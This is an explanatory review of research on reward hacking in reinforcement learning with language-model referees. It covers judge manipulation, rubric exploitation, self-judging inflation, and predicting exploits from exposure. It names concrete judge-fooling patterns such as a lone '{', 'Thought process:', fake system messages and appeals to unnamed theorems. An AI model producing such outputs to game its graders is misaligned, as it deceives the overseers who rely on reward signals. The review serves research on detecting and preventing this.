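The training referees were Qwen3 models that had learned to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning referees had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and gave a score immediately. The reasoning referees had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters and wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained three players (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps.

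Under the non-reasoning referees, the players' gold scores followed the usual curve, rising and then falling badly, while most players eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the referee that trained them. Larger referees raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, but no strength prevented the fall either.

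Under the reasoning referees with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, the players' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Under the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning referee, they still declined. The difference had little to do with how well the referees agreed with the gold referee before the players trained, as the table shows. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement.

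| Training referee | Agreement with gold referee | Players' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold referee | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold referee | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold referee | 89.3 | Very high |

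When Liu and colleagues read the Llama player's answers, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Its answers instead contained text that misled judging models into giving high scores, so the gold scores alone would have made reasoning referees look like a clear success. The player used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold referee's instructions already included a warning about this kind of manipulation, and rewriting them several times didn't help.

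The strategy also worked on judges that were not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The table gives scores for two Llama players, one trained under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning referee and the other under an 8-billion-parameter referee that compared answers in pairs. It also includes OpenAI's o3 and a much larger Llama model for comparison.

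| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise referee | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring referee | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Taken at face value, these scores would put an 8-billion-parameter model about level with o3. The players trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

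The gold referee probably missed this because it shared some blind spots with the successful referees, which had learned to copy its reasoning. A gold label separates improvement from exploitation only if its errors differ from the training referee's, and here a player that learned to fool the training referee would also fool the gold referee. The referees that had learned to reason without imitation fit this explanation, because their players scored well with them and badly with the gold referee.

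Liu and colleagues interpret the same comparison more favourably, concluding that access to the gold referee's reasoning makes a training referee more effective. The two readings are compatible if "effective" just means better at raising gold scores. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 was fooled as well. Different language models must share some of these blind spots.

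The players' early, slower gains may include real improvement, but checking would take human judges or exact answers. Either way, this looks like the active manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned about, and it didn't require a player stronger than its judges, since Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

### Referees that mark against a rubric

Checking a player with several judges from different developers reduces the risk that they all share one model's blind spots. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check players trained on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The training referee marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

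Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B under two referees. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold referee, agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the referee's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak referee, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end the whole panel rejected most of the credit that training was adding to the reward. The strong referee greatly reduced exploitation but didn't end it. With that referee, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend.

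Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical players on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The player trained under the weak referee improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The player trained under the strong referee reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The paper reports that the weak-referee player lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The fall is mild compared with those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and some of it could be chance because each configuration was run only once.

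The weak referee's reward was at or near its highest at the end of every run, even when the panel's scores had already peaked, so it gave no indication of when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a usable warning in the player's own probabilities. They had the player write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the player learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, and calculating it requires no outside judge.

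Exploitation didn't grow faster with larger players. For players with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new medical credits rejected started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger players earned better scores from the panel. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' comparison of two player sizes, which used older models and a very different kind of referee.

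The two referees also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general difficulties in applying rubrics, not quirks of one model.

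Even a referee that applies a rubric perfectly can only reward what the rubric contains. The panel of judges compared the medical player trained under the strong referee with the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained player on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

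About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The player's answers became nearly three times as long, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists excessive length, flattery and self-praise among the usual exploits in this kind of training.

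The size of this reversal depends partly on the judging instructions. For judging without the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues gave instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one, which favours the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points in the same comparison.

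## Is it the gap that causes exploitation, or the referee's own weakness?

The evidence so far suggests that exploitation comes more from the referee's own errors than from the capability gap between referee and player. But the only experiment designed to separate the two explanations used small models, and all but one of its referees were at least as large as their players. Nobody has yet run that kind of test with a player far more capable than its referee, which is the case that worries people most.

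If the capability gap is the cause, exploitation depends on how far the referee is ahead of or behind the player. A referee that is safe for a weak player then becomes unsafe for a strong one, so developers have to keep replacing referees as players improve. If the referee's own weakness is the cause, exploitation depends on which wrong answers the referee accepts, and how many, regardless of the player. A good enough referee could then outlast several generations of players.

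### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

Most experiments fit both explanations. Kenton and colleagues, for example, found that exploitation came sooner when they weakened their frozen referee. But a weaker referee makes more errors and is also further behind the player, so both explanations predict that result. Any experiment that compares several referees against one player has this problem, because the gap widens whenever the referee is weaker.

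A crossed design, which trains several players against several referees, can help separate the two explanations. Researchers can then compare pairings where the gap is similar but the referees differ. The most useful comparisons are those where the two explanations predict opposite results. For example, a mediocre referee may have a larger lead over a very weak player than a good referee has over a fairly strong one. In that case, the mediocre referee should resist exploitation longer if the gap is what matters, but be exploited first if the referee's own weakness is.

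### Wang's twelve pairings

Wang ran this kind of experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The players were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Both trained against four referees: Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. The smaller player also trained against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion. The larger player also trained against Qwen3-0.6B, the only referee smaller than its player. Each of the 12 pairings had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps. Training used no KL penalty, and the referees answered "Yes" or "No" immediately, without written reasoning.

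For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the referee accepted 80% of the player's correct answers before training, and then left it there. The main measure is the fooled fraction, which is how far the false-positive rate (FPR) has moved from its starting value towards 1:

fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR at the start) / (1 − FPR at the start)

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen referee, for instance, at first accepted 22% of the larger player's wrong answers and later accepted 54%. The fooled fraction is this increase divided by the largest possible increase, 0.32 / 0.78, or about 0.41. A fraction of 1 would mean that the referee accepted every wrong answer.

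Onset measures how fast exploitation develops. It is the step at which the fooled fraction first reaches 0.5 in two consecutive five-step windows. Wang later added a second version with a threshold of 0.3. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and it measures the level exploitation reaches.

Before training any player against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen referee, Wang chose two comparisons, each between two referee-player pairings. In the table, the referee's lead is the logit gap defined earlier.

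| Comparison | Player | Qwen referee | Referee's lead | Starting AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

If the capability gap causes exploitation, a referee with a larger lead over the players should not be fooled sooner or end up fooled more. The opposite happened in both comparisons. In comparison A, the referee with the larger lead reached onset about 3.5 times sooner, and its plateau was twice as high.

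It would be hard to save the gap explanation by weighting judging and solving differently in the logit gap. On Wang's figures, the order of the leads reverses in both comparisons only if solving gets less than about a fifth of the weight of judging, and the "gap" would then mostly measure the referee. The referee that gave way sooner also has the larger lead when the gap is measured as a ratio of parameters.

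A simpler check is to keep the same referee and change the player. Replacing the smaller player with the larger one shrinks the referee's lead, so if the gap causes exploitation, the plateau should rise.

| Referee | Plateau with 0.5B player | Plateau with 1.5B player |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.374 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3B | 0.834 | 0.802 |

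Exploitation rose with the capability gap under only one referee, and that rise vanishes once Wang corrects for right answers that the grading program had misread as wrong. The timing is less clear. Under the 7-billion-parameter referee, the larger player reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 much sooner, but the two players reached 0.3 at about the same step. The 0.5 threshold is just above that referee's plateau, so small fluctuations determine whether a run crosses it, and three of the smaller player's four runs never did.

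### What the correlations can and can't settle

Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the plateau and the referee's starting AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Referees that judged better at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. The correlation between the plateau and the referee's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

That seems to favor the referee account, but Wang can't formally separate the two correlations because the interval for their difference extends to zero. The two measures differ only in the player's term, and there were only two players. For onset, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

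AUC is also an incomplete measure of a referee's weakness. Of the two 3-billion-parameter referees, Llama had a much lower AUC than Qwen when judging the smaller player (0.762 against 0.844), yet their plateaus were almost equal. Within each family, the larger referee was exploited less, but size did not predict exploitation well across families. Against the same 0.5-billion-parameter player, the plateaus of the three referees with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. If the size ratio determined the depth of exploitation, these three plateaus should have been nearly identical.

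Wang looked for a better way than AUC to predict the plateau before training. The best of eight candidates on the first eight pairings was a calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance of an answer being right rises with the referee's score. Wang fixed this prediction in advance and tested it on three referees that were not used to choose it. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of referees correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. But a random guess would order three referees perfectly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

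### Were the players learning anything?

No pairing's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 percentage points at any check. Gold labels raised the larger player's accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the referees were at least part of the problem for that player. The damage varied a great deal by referee. After 150 steps, the smaller player's accuracy was still 33% under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen referee but had fallen to 2% under the smallest OLMo-2 model.

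Accuracy looked better on the answers sampled during training, where it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 51% to 74%. Wang checked four of these by having the player always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, and accuracy barely changed. The players had mostly become more consistent at giving answers they already favoured. Training on gold labels had the same early effect, so this wasn't a sign of exploitation. But someone watching only the training answers could easily have mistaken it for new ability.

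The wrong answers that the referees accepted contained ordinary mistakes. The players hadn't found a phrase that fooled the referees or learned to pad their answers. In a sample of 220 accepted wrong answers from across the pairings, 127 went wrong in the plan for solving the problem, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. Arithmetic mistakes were no more common under the weaker Qwen referees, and in every pairing but one the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

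The pairing with the smaller referee settled little, though it should have been the most informative. With the same player, Qwen3-0.6B plateaued at 0.98 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen referee at 0.965. The larger referee's plateau was already so high that the smaller one had almost no room to do worse. Qwen3-0.6B also solved nearly as many problems as the player, came from a different model family and used a different prompt format, so it's hard to call this a test of a referee that has fallen behind.

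These results come from one task, one prompt, players of at most 1.5 billion parameters and a handful of runs per pairing. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Wang designed the stages, checked the results and takes responsibility for them. Wang also fixed a written plan before each stage, but some measures, including the plateau and the 0.3 threshold, came after some of the results. I think the two chosen comparisons are good evidence that the gap alone doesn't explain exploitation in small models, but an independent replication would be very useful.

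### A model judging its own answers

Exploitation doesn't require a capability gap, as Zhou's self-judging experiment shows. Qwen3-4B was both player and referee, and it trained on pairs of its own answers to prefer the ones it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

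The same thing happened when Zhou repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each judging itself. By the end, acceptance exceeded accuracy by 53 to 64 percentage points at every size. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, acceptance didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the self-judging caused the inflation.

The gap was in the referee's favour, because the player had to answer without its usual written reasoning, while the same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a referee. So exploitation doesn't require the player to be more capable than the referee. Larger referees that weren't used in training also accepted wrong answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of them at the start of training and 77% after it. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed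 still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

Zhou's other runs give some support to the view that the referee's own weakness causes exploitation. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at first, and that rate then rose less than Qwen's. But starting strict doesn't always prevent a large rise. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was initially the strictest of the Qwen models, yet its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 44% to 93%. Chance also affects the outcome. In five otherwise identical runs in which Gemma-3-12B judged itself, three showed clear exploitation and two showed none.

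Both accounts leave out how often the player is wrong. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most the player's error rate. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason in full, its accuracy started at 84%, and acceptance ended only 8.6 points above accuracy. The referee was still accepting 54% of the wrong answers, but there weren't many of them. On a fixed task, a stronger player may do less damage because it has fewer wrong answers to get accepted. The capability gap becomes worrying again when developers give the stronger player harder tasks.

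### Making the referee answer first

Zhou blames anchoring, where a referee that sees a finished answer rates how plausible it seems instead of working out whether it is right. Telling the referee to recompute the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the player's answer only if they matched. False positives fell to 1.2%, even though the referee could see the player's answer the whole time.

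The reason is easy to see. A referee that really does work independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − referee's solve rate

The referee can solve 93% of the problems that the player got wrong, so its false positive rate would be at most 7% if it worked independently. Under the recompute instruction the rate was 71.9%, far too high for the referee to have been working independently.

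In a stricter version, the referee solves the problem without seeing the player's answer. Zhou used this as the training reward, and the referee accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented exploitation, but the player's accuracy stayed flat. Some of the benefit may come from giving the referee more tokens to reason with. In the experiment with a Gemma player, the ordinary referee had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the one that solved the problem first had 2,048 and could reason before answering.

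Suppose a weak referee solves only 30% of the problems that its player gets wrong. The upper limit on its false positive rate rises to 70%, although the actual rate could be much lower because two independent mistakes rarely give the same number. The bigger problem is that the referee may reject many correct answers. It accepts a correct answer only if it found that answer too, so if it also solves only 30% of the problems that the player gets right, it rejects 70% of the player's correct answers.

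During training, when the referee gets a problem wrong, it will usually reject all eight answers in a group, including any correct ones, and the player learns nothing. If one of the eight repeats the referee's mistake, that answer is reinforced as strongly as possible. Having the referee answer first protects it, but only by giving up the advantage that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

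Zhou's programming experiment partly tests this question. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a referee picked the one it rated highest. Zhou measured how far the share of these picks that the referee accepted exceeded the share that passed hidden tests.

| Qwen3 referee | Judging directly | Answering first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| 4B | Not reported | 0.308 |
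| 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| 14B | Not reported | 0.225 |

Answering first helped the 8-billion-parameter referee but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The pattern was much the same when the referee had to write a complete program first instead of only sketching the method. Programs can't be compared by exact match, so the limit on false positives doesn't strictly apply here.

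None of these referees was smaller than the player, so the remedy failed without any gap in size. The result depended on whether the referee could do the task. The Gemma experiment supports this. Its player had 12 billion parameters and its referee only 4 billion, but the referee could solve 93% of the problems, and it accepted only about 0.5% of the wrong answers. None of Zhou's tests paired a referee answering first with a player that was clearly better at the task, but the arithmetic makes it fairly safe to infer that the remedy fails there too.

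### A fixed reward and a growing player

The best evidence that the gap causes exploitation comes from outside language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small agents on nine deliberately flawed reward formulas in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They kept the formulas fixed and increased the agents' size. The true reward fell under five of the nine formulas, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

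In one traffic simulation, agents were meant to shorten commutes but were rewarded for the cars' average speed. Smaller agents let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger agents stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed because highway traffic moved faster, but the average commute got much longer. Both groups had the same flawed reward formula, but only the larger agents exploited the flaw.

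So the player's ability can matter even when the reward doesn't change, sometimes abruptly. Wang acknowledges that testing only two sizes of player can't rule out such a threshold. But the true reward didn't fall for four of the nine formulas, and in the Atari game the larger agents typically scored better on the true measure too. The rewards were also fixed formulas, not language models reading an argument, so it's hard to say how often such thresholds would occur with model referees.

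Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used much larger language models. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain from training on mathematics, programming and science questions fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the player grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. You would expect this if a referee is less useful for training a player larger than itself. But the gains also shrank with player size under a reward model of 200 billion parameters, which no player exceeded, so perhaps the larger players just had less room to improve. Hou and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not false positives, so the shrinking gains may have nothing to do with exploitation.

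They also varied the reward model. With a 9-billion-parameter player and four sampled answers per question, training raised the average score from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. But the smaller reward model produced the better player on a test of general chat quality, so a larger referee isn't always better on tasks where quality is a matter of preference.

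*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2025) is the larger-scale study closest in design to Wang's. According to Wang's summary, it varied both the player and the referee from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing, and found that the referee's size mattered most, even when the referee was already far larger than the player. That favours the referee account, because a simple gap account doesn't obviously explain why a referee with a large lead would keep benefiting from more size. The paper deserves limited weight because it was rejected at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and creative writing has no answer key.

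### Accurate referees that players still exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a case where a more accurate referee wasn't safer, although one might expect it to be if the referee's weakness is what matters. Their referees had an easier job than Wang's or Zhou's, because they could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the player's answer was equivalent. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the referee looked only at those the program had rejected. The player was Qwen2.5-7B.

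The researchers gave a referee with 1.5 billion parameters further training in judging answers. On a fixed set of answers, the share of correct ones it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. They then used its judgements as the reward for training a player. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, which served as the gold label, fell steeply. The player had learned to submit either a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or long stretches of gibberish.

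Before the extra training, the same referee was less accurate but was not visibly exploited. The player it trained also did better, averaging 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the player trained by the later version. Both versions of the referee had the same number of parameters and trained the same player, so the size gap between referee and player can't explain the difference.

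The original referee was not clearly more robust than the retrained one. Huang and colleagues tested both with wrong answers consisting of empty symbols. The original accepted 24% of them and the retrained version 30%, which isn't a large difference. The original was also more easily fooled by gibberish (21% against 11%). Huang and colleagues suggest that their players weren't strong enough to exploit the original's flaws. I doubt this, because the same player, starting from the same point, discovered the empty-symbol trick against the retrained referee. Chance may be a better explanation, since the player may never have stumbled on the trick while training against the original.

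Larger referees were generally harder to fool in these tests, but specialisation could undo the benefit. The general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 1.2% of the planted answers on average, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12%. The most robust referees were two small xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning that a planted phrase could steer. The larger of them has 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as the player. When Huang and colleagues trained the player against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold score throughout.

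## Can one tell before training whether a referee is good enough for its players?

One can only partly tell before training whether a referee is good enough for its players. The usual check, the referee's accuracy on a fixed test set, is a poor guide, as Huang and colleagues found with their retrained referee. Checks that also use what the player writes work better, at least for known flaws.

### Why a fixed test set misleads

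A test set contains answers that some model has already written, but the player's answers change during training. An error too rare to affect the test score can become the player's usual answer once the referee rewards it.

Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 kinds of worthless answer that are known to fool referees, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Their player, Qwen2.5-1.5B, originally produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so a random test set of 1,000 of its answers would have about a 90% chance of containing none. One of their referees scored 98% on an even mix of the player's right and wrong answers, yet accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

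An average score can also hide the questions the referee can't answer itself, where it has no reliable answer to compare with the player's. Developers can supply a reference answer, but they need to choose it carefully, as Singh and colleagues note, citing Krumdick and colleagues (2025). The referee may still ignore it, since *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that model judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Its experiments created these conflicts by swapping in artificial references, so they don't show how often a judge would override a correct one.

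### Predicting exploitation from exposure

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw a player would exploit first. For each pattern, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded answers it should produce per training step at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share of the player's answers that show the pattern × share of problems on which the referee accepts it

They estimated the player's share by sampling 4,000 answers before training, about 5% of the number sampled in one training run. They estimated the referee's share by showing the referee the pattern as an answer to 471 problems.

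In one run, the player wrote "{" in 2.46% of its answers, or about 6.3 of the 256 answers in each step. The referee accepted "{" on 69% of problems, so the exposure was about 4.3. The player exploited "{" first, although the referee accepted "Thought process:" more often, on 86% of problems. The player had written "Thought process:" in only 0.66% of its answers, for an exposure of about 1.5.

A player of this size wouldn't normally write so many brackets. Without intervention, the exposure of all 14 patterns together would have been below 0.03, even with a referee that accepted every one. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the player on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting players so that every pattern appeared once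 at each percentage.

They then trained these players for 300 steps against seven referees, in 33 runs. The referees were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the player's answer matched it. With 14 patterns in each run, exploitation could have occurred 462 times. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of the player's evaluation answers that were accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened 14 times, in 12 of the runs.

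In all 12 runs, the player first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the referee accepted most often in only 6 runs, and the one the player wrote most often in only 2. Exposure also separated exploited patterns from the rest, with an AUC of 0.974 on the 24 runs with the four main referees. But the referee's acceptance rate alone reached an AUC of 0.937, so exposure is mainly useful for predicting which flaw the player will exploit first. Test accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. Players exploited the more accurate referees slightly more often, though with only four referees this may be chance.

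Exploitation began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 4 would take off at around step 70. With the four main referees, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. In 8 of 9 runs with the three other referees, this cut-off correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur.

These results also help explain the difference between Huang and colleagues' two referees, which might otherwise look like luck. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting players against both. On hard problems, the players exploited the retrained referee in all three runs and the original in only one, which was the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. The retrained referee accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. The gap was much smaller in Huang and colleagues' averages over many kinds of empty symbols (30% and 24%).

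### Testing the prediction

Planting 14 patterns at once took up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the player wrote one pattern more often and the referee accepted the other more often. Here are three of the six runs.

| Referee | Planted pattern | Share of player's answers | Accepted by referee | Exposure | Exploited from |
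|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
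| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, within the range of steps the researchers had recorded before training.

Exploitation occurred in all three runs with planted patterns and in none of the three matching control runs, which used the same fine-tuning without the patterns. No player exploited xVerify-0.5B either. It had only a third of the player's parameters, but it almost never accepted any of the patterns.

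In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the player would exploit first in three of the four. When the rule blocked the pattern that the player had originally exploited first, it delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the player moved on to another pattern.

The fourth prediction failed for an instructive reason. The predicted pattern was the fake system message, which the referee accepted 30% of the time, but the referee also accepted 26% of the player's answers overall. GRPO reinforces an answer only if it does better than its group, so a pattern that the referee accepts about as often as any other answer gains very little. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes this into account:

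score = player's share × (pattern's acceptance rate − q) / √[q(1 − q)]

Here q is the share of all the player's answers that the referee accepted before training. This raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, but it was a secondary analysis and missed the same prediction.

Problem difficulty mattered too. All the exploitation occurred on problems the player had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread. An accepted exploit stood out more from its group on the hard problems, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. But the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

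### Do trained referees age?

Exposure depends on the current player, so a referee that suits that player may not suit the next one. Singh and colleagues used Olympiad-style mathematics problems to test how well referees trained on older models' answers judge newer models' answers. The older models solved about 25% of the problems and the newer ones about 45%. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The referee had to pick the correct answer twice, with the order reversed the second time, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

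They trained three models as referees by having them imitate correct judgements, by DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones), and by both together. The table gives the scores for the combined method on questions new to the referees.

| Referee | Trained on older answers, judging older | Trained on older answers, judging newer | Trained on newer answers, judging newer |
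|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

With every method, referees trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop probably occurred because the newer answers were harder to judge, since the same three models also did between 2.7 and 4.7 points worse on them before any training as referees. A question entered the data only if the model answering it had got it both right and wrong, and such questions are likely to be harder when that model is stronger.

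A better measure of ageing is how much retraining improves a referee's scores on the same newer answers. Scores rose in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In the paper's text, the 7.6-point gain is for Mistral-24B trained with DPO, but in the raw scores that referee gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B, trained with the combined method, gained 7.6. Retraining did little harm on older answers, where scores changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points.

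It takes less compute to keep the old referee and train it a little longer on the newer answers. Singh and colleagues favour this because it makes the referee's scores on older and newer answers more even. But on the newer answers it added only 0 to 3.3 points to referees trained with DPO, compared with 4.3 to 7.0 points from training from scratch on the newer answers.

New questions lowered referees' scores more than new players did. Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers with the combined method, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to its training questions but 71.1% on answers to new questions, though the same models wrote both sets. A developer who tests a referee on familiar questions will overestimate how well it judges answers to new ones.

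### How many gold labels does a check need?

A developer needs gold labels to measure how well a referee judges a new player, and one way to need fewer is to use the referee's verdicts as well. Suppose the referee accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers with gold labels, it accepts 78, but only 70 of the 100 are correct. The referee's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on those, so the corrected estimate of the player's accuracy is 72%.

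Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the referee's verdicts are right no more often than the player's answers, no unbiased correction can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the referee supplies.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the referee's verdicts and the gold labels, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as the MCC:

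gold labels needed with the referee / gold labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

Under that condition, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. To see why, suppose the player gets 90 of 100 answers right and the referee misjudges 10 of the 100. The table shows how many gold labels could replace 1,000, assuming unlimited verdicts.

| The referee's 10 mistakes | MCC | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 correct answers | 0.67 | 556 |
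| Rejects 5 correct answers and accepts 5 wrong ones | 0.44 | 802 |
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |

Even in the first row, where the referee catches every wrong answer, half of the answers it rejects are correct. In the last row, the referee is right 90% of the time but accepts every answer, so its verdicts add no information.

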